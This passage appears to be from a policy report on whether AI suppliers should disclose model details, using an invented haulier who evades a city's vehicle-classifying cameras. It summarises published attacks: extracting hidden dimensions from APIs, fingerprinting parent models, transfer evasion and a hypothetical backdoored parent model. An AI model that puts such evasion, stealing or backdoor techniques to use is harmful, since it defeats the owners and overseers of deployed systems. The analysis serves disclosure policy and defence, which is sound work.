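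The most useful detail to an attacker in such records is the name of the parent model, which some of them include. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a military laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia chips and named the two language models it planned to run on them, with their sizes. Because the buyer revealed the parent model, a supplier could not have kept it secret by withholding the name.

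Papers and patents can add facts about training. Reuters reviewed more than 80 of them from China and found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). That is information about *D*, the training data, and it came from the researchers' own publications. (China has meanwhile restricted foreign access to many of its dissertations.)

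This evidence supports the first premise at the level of a whole programme, because patient readers can learn who buys AI, from whom, for what purpose and sometimes which parent model it is built on. It offers little support for the second premise, because the researchers wanted to inform policy and did not try to attack anything. The PLA also seems to have had a good reason to be so open. Probasco and colleagues think it was probably trying to attract companies that had never worked for the military, and it could hardly have done that with secret requests.

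### How AI changes the cost of reading

The CSET studies give a rough idea of how much more a small team can now read. The 2021 researchers analysed 343 contracts, and the 2026 researchers started from a set about 26 times as large. AI explains only part of the increase, because the later study also covered a longer period and counted more kinds of technology as AI-related. The researchers did not report a detailed error rate or how many hours the model saved, although McFaul and colleagues checked a sample by hand and described the model's work as fast and accurate.

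Attackers also use AI to research their targets. In March 2026 MITRE added an entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026), to ATT&CK, its general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The entry covers attackers who ask public chatbots and similar services to find, combine and analyse public information about a target. It lists two groups, APT42, which used language models to look for official email addresses and research potential business partners, and Kimsuky, which used them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts to target with fraudulent emails. MITRE considers the technique hard to prevent or detect because most of it happens where the target can't see it. Both groups wanted information about people and organisations, and neither case shows anyone using AI to work out how a model was built.

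It is less clear how reliably AI does this kind of research. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that evaluation had lagged behind demonstrations. More than twenty of the studies named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often a system for researching public sources produced them. It found a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Even at that rate, a conclusion that needed four facts would include at least one invented fact about 15 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. That would matter to someone processing thousands of tenders, but the haulier has only four documents and can easily check them.

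The choice of test also affects the results. In one benchmark that Palmieri and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 per cent. In another, based on security analysts' actual work, no model produced acceptable results on the hardest tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result is a good guide to what current models can do.

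A dissertation only helps the haulier if they can use it, and rebuilding a model from a written description used to take a specialist. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, measures how well AI agents can do this. An agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers and must write and run code that reproduces its results, without using the original code. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21 per cent of the available marks. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were studying for doctorates scored 41 per cent after 48 hours of work, while the best agent tested on the same papers scored 27 per cent. The organisers also gave the agents clarifications of each paper, which suggests that the text alone was not always enough.

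Those agents are several generations old, and current ones can do far more programming without help, so the 2025 scores are best treated as a minimum. The scores also measure only whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results. Like the Brown group's work on GPT-2, they do not show whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the original.

An amateur with an AI agent could plausibly go from a pile of public documents to a working attack on a particular product, but this is a forecast, not yet a measured result. The haulier's main obstacle was the skill needed to understand a 200-page dissertation and train a model from it, rather than access to the documents, and agents are making that skill easier to obtain.

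However, making skill easier to obtain raises both *p*, the chance of a successful attack when a fact is public, and potentially *q*, the chance when the fact is secret, so withholding the fact does not necessarily become more worthwhile. A haulier who can build only one surrogate benefits from knowing which of the six parents the firm chose. If the haulier has an agent that can build all six in a weekend, he can design the pattern to work on every one of them, and then has much less need of the case study, the chip maker's list or the tender.

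## Whether secrecy about a model protects it

The third premise is that the attacker could not get the withheld facts as easily elsewhere. Alternative sources include other organisations' documents and the model itself, whose answers contain clues about how the developer built it. Cryptographers faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, and people who argue against secrecy in computer security still cite their solution.

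### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern version is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a short secret, such as a number, that users can easily change.

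An army hands out its cipher to many units, so the enemy will probably capture a copy eventually. An army that relied on a secret design would then have to invent a new cipher and retrain everyone, while one that relied on the key would only have to send out a new key. The principle does not require publishing the design, and governments often keep their own ciphers secret as an extra precaution.

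This settles whether the datasheet can name the camera's parent model only if some part of the camera's system can do the job of the key. The argument would be that the firm designed the camera badly if it is safe only while nobody knows its parent model, and that naming the parent does no harm if the camera is safe anyway.

### What could serve as the key

A cryptographic key has to be easy to replace and practically impossible to guess, and a nearly correct guess has to be useless. A modern 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher, decrypting a message with even one bit of the key wrong produces gibberish.

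An attacker may not need the model's parameters, although they look like the best candidate for a secret key. The camera firm has not published them, and nobody could guess millions of numbers, but a transfer attack requires only a roughly similar surrogate, and the parent model's parameters are public. Changing the key would also mean retraining and retesting the model. If the firm started from the same parent and used the same photographs, the new model would probably repeat many of the old one's mistakes, so an old attack might still work.

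The training data are even harder to replace. The firm would have to photograph the traffic again, and even then the haulier could take similar pictures from beside the same roads.

Random choices come closest to being easy to create and change. They can make an attack harder, but they don't protect a model as well as a key would. For example, the camera could shift, crop or rescale each picture slightly at random before classifying it. The haulier could not predict the next shift, but would not need to, because attacks such as CW-EOT already allow for small shifts. The firm could use larger random changes, but at some point the camera would start to misclassify ordinary vehicles.

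### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Cryptographers can safely publish a design because they know how to build ciphers that resist people who have read it. Nobody has a general defence that protects a fully known model from evasion. Biggio and colleagues called the design of general-purpose secure classifiers an open problem in 2014, and recent experiments suggest that it still is. In the 2026 tests on detectors of AI-generated images, attackers with full access defeated two of the three detectors every time. Models with special defences do better, but they still make many more errors under attack than on ordinary pictures.

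The firm's camera probably isn't safe from someone who knows everything about it, and a competitor's probably isn't either. Kerckhoffs's principle is a goal for designers, and it does not show that a particular disclosure about an imperfect system, such as the firm's datasheet, is harmless.

This doesn't mean the firm should rely on secrecy. Biggio and colleagues warn that relying on "unjustified secrets" can lead to "catastrophic unforeseen vulnerabilities". They treat secrecy as an addition to sound design, and think anyone who assumes something is secret should be able to justify that assumption. To assume the parent's name is secret, the firm would have to explain why the haulier could not guess it, find it in another document or work it out from the camera's behaviour.

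Researchers therefore usually test a model against an attacker who knows at least the learning algorithm and the features, and often everything about the model. In the method Biggio and Roli describe, the tester strengthens the attack in steps and records the model's accuracy at each one. A model that is more accurate than another on ordinary inputs may be easier to fool.

The camera firm could use such tests to measure how much its secrets protect the camera. In an invented example, it tries patterns of a fixed size on pictures of lorries. The camera still recognises 30 per cent of the lorries when the testers have everything, 70 per cent when they have only the public documents, and 75 per cent when those documents leave out the parent's name. Withholding the name would then raise recognition by 5 percentage points, and withholding everything outside the public documents would raise it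 by 40. The firm could get real figures without publishing anything.

### Working out a model's size from its answers

A company that publishes very little about a model may still reveal some of its properties by selling access to it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or architecture, and Google withheld the size of its PaLM 2 model. In early 2024 two teams found a way to learn one dimension of such models through the interfaces paying customers used.

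A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden dimension. It multiplies this list by a large table of parameters, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × (list of *h* numbers).

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *h* is only a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of *W*. If *h* were 2, anyone with two different lists of scores could normally build every other list by combining them. An outsider can find *h* by collecting many lists and counting how many are independent of one another, because the count stops rising when it reaches *h*.

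Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six models whose dimensions were public, and came within one of the correct dimension for five of them. They then tried it on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. Finding the dimensions of two small models, 1,024 and 2,048, cost $1 and $2. For two versions of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the team not to publish those dimensions. For less than $20, the team also recovered all of *W* for the two small models, apart from an unavoidable mathematical ambiguity.

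Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had the same idea at about the same time and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their count stopped between 4,600 and 4,650, but they put the true dimension at 4,096 because developers traditionally choose a power of two and faulty outputs would only raise the count. This estimate is weaker than the confirmed ones. One of the OpenAI models Carlini and colleagues measured has a dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

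Both teams relied on optional settings that let customers see some of the scores and adjust them. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, which made the attack harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues say that removing the adjustment setting altogether would stop the attack, but customers use that setting to block unwanted words, among other things. Carlini and colleagues also suggested that the provider could add small random components to the scores so that the model appears larger than it is.

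Researchers have since found other methods. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents a way to estimate a model's hidden dimension, depth and number of parameters through an interface as restrictive as those of leading models. The technique relies partly on response times, which Carlini and colleagues deliberately did not use. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the 2024 analysis one layer further into the model.

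The hidden dimension is of little use to an attacker by itself, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning the final layer. Knowing how a model resizes and divides up a picture could be more useful. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) infers this for models that accept both pictures and text, and uses it to make altered pictures transfer better between models. The camera firm's datasheet omits similar details.

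### Identifying the parent from its descendants

A fine-tuned model tends to retain some of its parent's behaviour, so an outsider may be able to identify the parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models the openings of random sentences and compared the next word each one produced. They concluded that a model derived from a suspected parent if its words matched the parent's more often than they matched those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

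*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by looking for inherited mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method selects 40 that the parent model consistently gets wrong in ways unrelated models seldom do. A model that makes the same odd mistakes is probably a descendant. In 770 comparisons, the method found 87.8 per cent of related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

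Accuracy depends heavily on the set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, four earlier methods, including Nikolić and colleagues', did about as well as guessing when the parent took plain text but many of the descendants expected a chat format. When both took plain text, Nikolić and colleagues' method was slightly better than the new one at ranking pairs overall. Neither study tested its method against a supplier trying to hide a model's origins.

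*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested a cheaper method, which compares the number of tokens that different services report for the same 30 texts. The method separated related from unrelated models perfectly in the 12 pairs used to develop it, but this result did not hold up on new pairs. Only six of 12 new pairs gave usable data, and the test recognised two of the four related pairs among them.

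False alarms also matter more when the attacker has many candidates to check. Suppose one of 100 public models is the parent, and the attacker tests them all with a method as accurate as Zhang and colleagues'. The attacker would get, on average, 0.88 correct matches and 0.99 false ones, so a flagged model would be the parent less than half the time. If a dissertation had narrowed the list to six, a flagged model would be the parent about 95 per cent of the time. (An attacker who took only the best match could do better in both cases.) Documents can therefore be useful even to an attacker who can query the model.

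An attacker who runs a website can sometimes identify the model controlling an AI agent that visits it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) consider a site that asks the agent multiple-choice questions about preferences, which have no right answers, and presents them as an access check. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red and GPT-5.6-Luna always chose blue. Ten such questions were enough to pick the right model from 25 candidates 99.0 per cent of the time. The method recognises models that the site's owner has tested in advance, and was not designed to identify the parent of a privately fine-tuned model.

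All of these are language models. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) is older but closest to the camera case. It describes a way to infer an image classifier's parent from its top answer alone, without any scores. For each candidate parent, the attacker prepares pairs of pictures that a descendant of that model should treat alike, then sends them to the product and compares the labels.

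The third premise therefore looks weak for the parent model of a product that anyone can query, unless the supplier takes steps to disguise the parent. The NCSC's example, a service built on a variant of an open-source language model, is one such case.

### What secrecy still buys

Withholding a fact can still make an attack harder. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) reviews the main attacks on open models and finds that all of them are possible to some extent with less access and information, but "inherently more difficult".

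Secrecy can also delay an attack. The earlier estimate that hiding the parent's name would save £20,000 holds only if the haulier never learns it. If the losses would have built up evenly over a year and the haulier works out the name after three months, hiding it saves only £5,000. The delay is worth more if the firm uses the time to change the model.

An attacker who has to query a model may also attract attention. Finding the hidden dimension took up to 2 million queries for the smallest OpenAI model and up to 40 million for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which a provider could well notice. Carlini and colleagues note that tools for spotting suspicious queries exist, but that other researchers have often defeated them. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, as the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude did. Newer methods are even harder to detect, and a provider has little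 chance of noticing one that uses only ten questions about favourite colours.

The haulier is in a much worse position, because each question means driving a lorry past the cameras and waiting for the bill. Zhang and colleagues' test has 40 questions, each repeated with the options in four different orders, so it needs 160 answers. If a test for cameras needed as many, each of the haulier's forty lorries would have to make four trips. The haulier would pay for most of them, and the city would have 160 photographs of lorries with unusual boards on the back. The parent's name could stay secret for years if the haulier can't buy or steal a camera. With a camera of its own, the haulier could run as many tests as necessary and might find information beyond the camera's answers, as the researchers who read Cylance's logs did.

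Secrecy probably matters most for military and other offline systems, which an enemy normally cannot query. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared military defences with open-source software. Outside programmers can find and fix flaws in published software, but an army that published the location of its land mines would learn little from outsiders.

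But an enemy can capture equipment. A drone that lands intact may contain the parameters used by every other drone running the same model, and the army can't replace a model as quickly as it can change a key. Kerckhoffs wrote his rule with this kind of loss in mind. Secrecy may protect an offline model very well until the first capture, but it may do little afterwards.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

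Publishing a fact can help defenders as well as attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate the model, told them that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely within weeks and send the fix to everyone.

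Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The city's cameras partly resemble both examples, because the firm may be able to update all of them overnight, but no update will make them immune to evasion.

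Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. The table applies them to the datasheet's line naming the parent model and to a dissertation chapter on why the camera confuses large vans with small lorries at dusk. The entries are this report's judgements about the invented case.

| Factor | Parent's name in the datasheet | Chapter on errors at dusk |
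|---|---|---|
| Could attackers discover it themselves? | Difficult without queries, unless most firms use the same parent | Fairly easy for a large fleet, by comparing bills with journeys |
| Would attackers share it? | Easily, since it is one name | Easily, since one sentence is enough |
| Would someone else publish it? | Other documents may narrow the choice | The engineer may also write a paper |
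| Will attackers read and understand it? | It means little to a layperson | It is long, but AI can summarise it |
| Is it enough for an attack? | No, the haulier still needs a surrogate and a pattern | Nearly, because the haulier can send small lorries at dusk |
| Can attackers use defensive knowledge? | Yes, known weaknesses of the parent help both sides | Yes, an account of a partial fix shows which errors remain |
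| Would defenders know anyway? | The firm does, but the city may not | The firm does, but the city may not |
| Can defenders use it? | Only with a specialist's help | Yes, the city can act on it directly |
| Will more people look for a solution? | Possibly, if the parent is popular | Probably only other camera makers |
| Does a good solution exist? | Only a partial one, such as retraining more layers | Better lighting, or staff who check pictures taken at dusk |
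| Is the solution easy to spread? | Yes, if the firm can update cameras remotely | Less so, because every site needs lamps or staff time |

On security alone, the parent's name probably helps attackers slightly more than it helps cities, because few cities could do much with it. The chapter is both more dangerous and more useful, because a haulier could exploit it without technical skill and the city could prevent much of the loss by installing lamps. The balance of harm and benefit depends largely on whether the city hears about the problem before the hauliers do.

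Publishing a fact makes the most difference to people who can use it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For the parent's name, the zone includes a haulier with a capable AI agent but no camera to experiment on. It excludes a competitor that could discover the name by buying and testing the camera, and a haulier that could not use the name because it has no means of building a surrogate.

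Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that attacks using AI often exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This reason applies less to a camera that one firm maintains. Their conclusion also leaves out the benefits of publication beyond security.

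They advise researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do, and to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. This conflicts with a simple reading of the third premise. Suppose the datasheet and an engineer's conference talk both name the parent. Removing the name from only one of them prevents no losses, so the firm could use each document as an excuse to leave the name in the other. Removing it from both might prevent the full £20,000 in losses. The third premise is therefore a fair test of what an attacker could learn by probing the camera, but the firm should apply it to its own documents together.

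## What buyers, regulators and researchers lose when documents say less

The fourth premise is that withholding a fact does less harm than it prevents. The harm it does, *C* in the earlier formula, is hard to estimate because it consists of many small losses to readers who may never find out what they missed. MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks, but nobody keeps a similar record of these losses, such as a city buying the wrong camera because a datasheet was too short.

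### What readers do with the details

Buyers use the details to compare products. Suppose one firm gives its camera's accuracy for each kind of vehicle and a rival gives only an average of 96 per cent. If lorries make up 5 per cent of traffic, the rival's camera could recognise only 60 per cent of lorries and 98 per cent of other vehicles and still average 96 per cent. A city that charges only lorries could lose a lot of money by buying it.

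Once the city has bought a camera, it needs to know the camera's weaknesses to work around them. The NCSC advises designers to consider what would happen if a model's error rate suddenly rose, and to put simple rules around the model. For example, the city could look up each number plate and flag any "van" that the licensing records list as a lorry. The city will only know that this check is worth paying for if the firm admits that the camera confuses vans with lorries.

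An auditor might test whether the camera treats some drivers unfairly. Vans converted to carry wheelchairs often have raised roofs, so the camera might classify them as lorries, and their owners would be charged the wrong amount. If the firm disclosed how many converted vans were in its training photographs, the auditor could judge whether this error was likely. Without that figure, the auditor could still drive some converted vans past a camera, but this would take more work.

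A researcher who wants to reproduce a result usually needs the training data or a full description of it. Even developers who let anyone download their models seldom provide either. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Hintersdorf and colleagues reviewed the attacks on open models and still concluded that the benefits of publishing large models outweigh the drawbacks, partly because outsiders can find faults and help fix them. They did not measure the benefits or the drawbacks, and they were writing about releasing whole models, which gives attackers far more than a datasheet does.

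### A flaw in the parent model

Suppose a university team discovers that somebody poisoned the camera's parent model before its maker released it. Models fine-tuned from it tend to misjudge any vehicle with a small white square on the back. The city would not find this kind of hidden fault, called a backdoor, by checking the camera's usual accuracy, because the model works normally on ordinary pictures.

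If the city has the parent model's name on file, it can search its records on the day of the announcement. It can then ask the firm whether the backdoor survived fine-tuning, and have staff check pictures of vehicles with white squares until the firm replies. Without the name, the city must first realise that the announcement might concern its cameras. It then has to ask the contractor, which asks the firm, and the engineer who chose the parent model may have left.

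The haulier does not need the parent's name for this attack. The announcement describes the mark, and trying it takes a sheet of white vinyl and one trip past a camera. Secrecy therefore slows the city more than the haulier. If the attack instead uses a pattern prepared on a surrogate, secrecy slows the haulier more, because the haulier needs to know or guess the parent before starting.

The city could also run the haulier's test by sticking a white square on one of its own lorries. For a less obvious flaw, it could hire a specialist to identify the parent model from the camera's outputs. It has as many cameras to experiment on as it likes, but it would have to suspect a problem before trying either approach.

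Some invented figures show how this affects the fourth premise. Suppose the backdoor costs the city £5,000 a week, and the city stops the losses after one week if it knows the parent's name and after ten if it does not. The nine extra weeks cost £45,000. If there is a one in ten chance of such an announcement each year, the expected cost of not knowing is £4,500 a year. In the earlier example, naming the parent also earned the firm £8,000 and saved other buyers £3,000, so withholding the name from everyone costs £15,500 in total. This is less than the £20,000 in expected losses that withholding prevents, but not by much. If the yearly chance were above one in five, withholding the name would do more harm than good.

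### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials would put the parent's name where the city could find it. The idea comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. When someone reports a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs instead of examining every program it owns.

The current general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries. It lists 17 fields, some for the SBOM itself, such as its author and date, and the rest for each software component, such as its name, producer, version and hash, a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are readable by people and programs.

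Under CISA's standard, the list should be complete enough for recipients to conclude that a newly reported flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them. If the component is listed, the supplier can follow up with a security advisory stating whether the product is actually vulnerable. For example, if the camera firm found that its own training had removed the backdoor, an advisory would save the city from checking thousands of photographs.

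CISA's guidance has no fields specific to AI and refers readers to separate work by the G7 countries. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025) set out the concept, and in May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 fields in seven groups. The table shows what the camera firm might enter, and which part of an attacker's knowledge each entry would add to.

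| Group | What the camera firm might enter | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool | None |
| System | Image size, preparation steps, connection to the billing software | *X* |
| Models | Parent model, architecture, hyperparameters, known weaknesses, links to research papers | *f* and part of *w* |
| Datasets | Names, sources, collection methods, statistical properties | *D* |
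| Infrastructure | Software libraries, a link to a list of hardware | Clues to *f* |
| Security | Defences, certificates, known vulnerabilities | Whether the model is defended |
| Performance | Resistance to manipulation, time in service | None of the four parts |

The model's "lineage" field, which records the parent model it was fine-tuned from, matters most for the backdoor. The camera model's own hash would not help, because fine-tuning changes the file and therefore the hash. Listing the parent model's hash instead of its name would not keep the name secret, since anyone could download the likely public models, calculate their hashes and look for a match.

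The G7 guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a list is not enough unless it is connected to tools that check for known vulnerabilities. These tools need catalogues of known flaws, which are much less developed for trained models than for software.

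### The objection that the list is a map for attackers

A complete list would give the haulier most of the information in the datasheet and the dissertation, and possibly a link to the dissertation.

People raised the same objection to SBOMs. In a 2021 fact sheet, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which wrote the original SBOM guidance, accepted that attackers could use the lists but argued that defenders would gain more. Attackers often try the same attack on everything they can reach, without checking what is inside, and they already have tools for identifying software. Suppliers also do not have to make their lists public.

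The first part of this reply works well for the white square, because the haulier can simply try it. It works less well for an attack prepared on a surrogate, where knowing the parent model's name saves the attacker considerable effort. An update cannot fix evasion as it can most software flaws, so the name may stay useful to an attacker for as long as the firm sells cameras based on that model.

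The point about not publishing the list applies equally to AI. CISA's guidance lets suppliers keep SBOMs from unauthorised readers, as long as authorised readers can still share the data and load it into their security tools. A supplier that leaves a field empty should say whether it does not know the answer or is withholding it, and recipients should have a way to ask about redacted security information. A customer may treat a list as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential details. For the city, an entry marked "withheld" is much better than a blank, because it shows that somebody has the answer.

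MITRE's ATLAS catalogue recommends keeping an AI bill of materials and limiting the technical information an organisation makes public. These recommendations conflict only if the bill of materials is public. The camera firm could take the parent's name out of the datasheet and give it in confidence to the city, the contractor and serious buyers. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the name reached the haulier anyway, the expected loss would be £6,000, plus any sales lost because some buyers read only the datasheet. Publishing the name would cost £20,000, and telling nobody would cost £15,500.

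But the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients, and a list that several hundred cities hold is not very secret. In many countries the haulier could also file a freedom of information request for the city's copy. The city might be able to refuse on commercial or security grounds, but it would be wise to agree on its response with the firm beforehand.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of disclosure, and it covers much larger companies than the camera firm. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. Each developer could earn one point for each of 100 disclosures about its flagship model: 34 about what went into the model (such as data and computing), 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its use.

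Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14 each.

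The 17-point fall overstates the change in the companies' behaviour. Only nine of the 100 criteria were the same as in 2024. Another 55 were new, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. They had also added four companies, none of which scored above 32. But there are other signs of a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent the year before. Some also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

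The totals matter less here than the particular facts, some of which would be more useful to an attacker than others.

| Fact | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Models from which this one derives | 7 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
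| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Energy used in training | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Security does not seem to explain most of the withholding, because the facts companies guard most closely do not seem to be the ones that help attackers most. Seven companies disclose which models theirs der, from, the most valuable fact for an evasion attack, although this is easy to disclose if a company built its model from scratch. None discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions. Attackers would have little use for that figure, but readers need it to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memory.

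### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, is the best-known example of a developer explaining why it withheld details. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

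More recent documents do not always give a reason for withholding details. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the training data only by broad type, such as public web pages and synthetic data, and calls the mixture proprietary. The word "proprietary" suggests a commercial reason more than a security one.

Wan and colleagues suggest several motives for disclosing less that companies are less likely to put in writing. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from naming their data. Companies that have spent heavily on computing may see their computing resources as an advantage over competitors. Reporting a model's risks could also help a customer who later sues. Of the companies that declined to take part in the Index, one said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a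 company that sells to businesses. But the three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, and business buyers have good reason to ask where a model came from.

Anthropic and Google have cited security for withholding some of the information the Index covers. Yet both disclose enough about their protections against model theft to earn the point for it, and Wan and colleagues think that companies can share this much with little or no loss of security. This shows that a subject can sound sensitive and still be safe to describe in outline, though it does not prove that the companies' other security concerns are insincere.

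### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

The two reasons can overlap. A competitor that wants to copy the camera model is both an attacker and a commercial rival, and a detailed account of the training would help it in either role. A claim that a fact would help someone evade the model is easier to judge.

In the earlier example, a camera firm removes its 91 per cent accuracy for vans from the datasheet and cites security. One way to test that explanation is to see whether the firm will show the city the figure under a confidentiality agreement. The city has no interest in defeating its own cameras, so if the firm still refuses, it is probably more worried about embarrassment or lost sales than about hauliers.

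What the firm continues to publish also matters. If it removes the figure for vans but keeps the 99 per cent for buses, hauliers can still tell from the datasheet which vehicles the camera handles well, and the firm has mainly hidden its worst result. If it names the parent model in a press release because the parent is famous, it can hardly cite security as a reason to leave the name out of the datasheet.

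Comparing suppliers can also help. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosures about data, computing and other inputs. Either IBM accepts a risk that its competitors do not, or the risk is smaller than they suggest. The comparison is imperfect, since IBM's models are probably less tempting targets than OpenAI's, but a company that says disclosure is impossible should be able to explain why IBM could do it.

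A firm with a real security reason for withholding information may be unable to explain it fully in public, because the explanation would reveal the weakness. It could still explain the reason to a regulator or an auditor, and some laws now provide for this.

### What the law requires, and who receives it

The EU's AI Act requires different information for different readers. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The table gives the current dates for the AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

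| Information | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation of high-risk systems | Authorities, on request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU: instructions for high-risk systems, including accuracy | Deployers | The same dates |
| EU: technical documentation of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
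| EU: details that other companies need to build on those models | Those companies | 2 August 2025 |
| EU: summary of those models' training data | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| California: safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: safety framework | The public | 1 January 2027 |

For high-risk systems, the earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing. The later one covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Developers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

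Under the EU AI Act, the most detailed documentation goes to the authorities, which must keep it confidential. The documentation of a high-risk system must describe its design, its architecture, the origin of its training data and its cybersecurity measures. A company that builds on a general-purpose model receives less, because the Act protects the developer's trade secrets, but it still gets the architecture, the number of parameters and some information about the data. The Act exempts many free, open-source models from both kinds of documentation, on the assumption that the important facts are already public.

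The public receives only the summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's template, it lists the names of large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. This information could also help someone poison the data. Wan and colleagues found that the AI Act had done little for public transparency by late 2025, but expected the summaries to improve it somewhat.

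California's SB 53 applies to developers of the very largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before releasing a new one, the developer must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. SB 53 does not require anyone to publish a model's parent, architecture or training data, so complying with it gives little help to someone planning an evasion attack. (Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data.)

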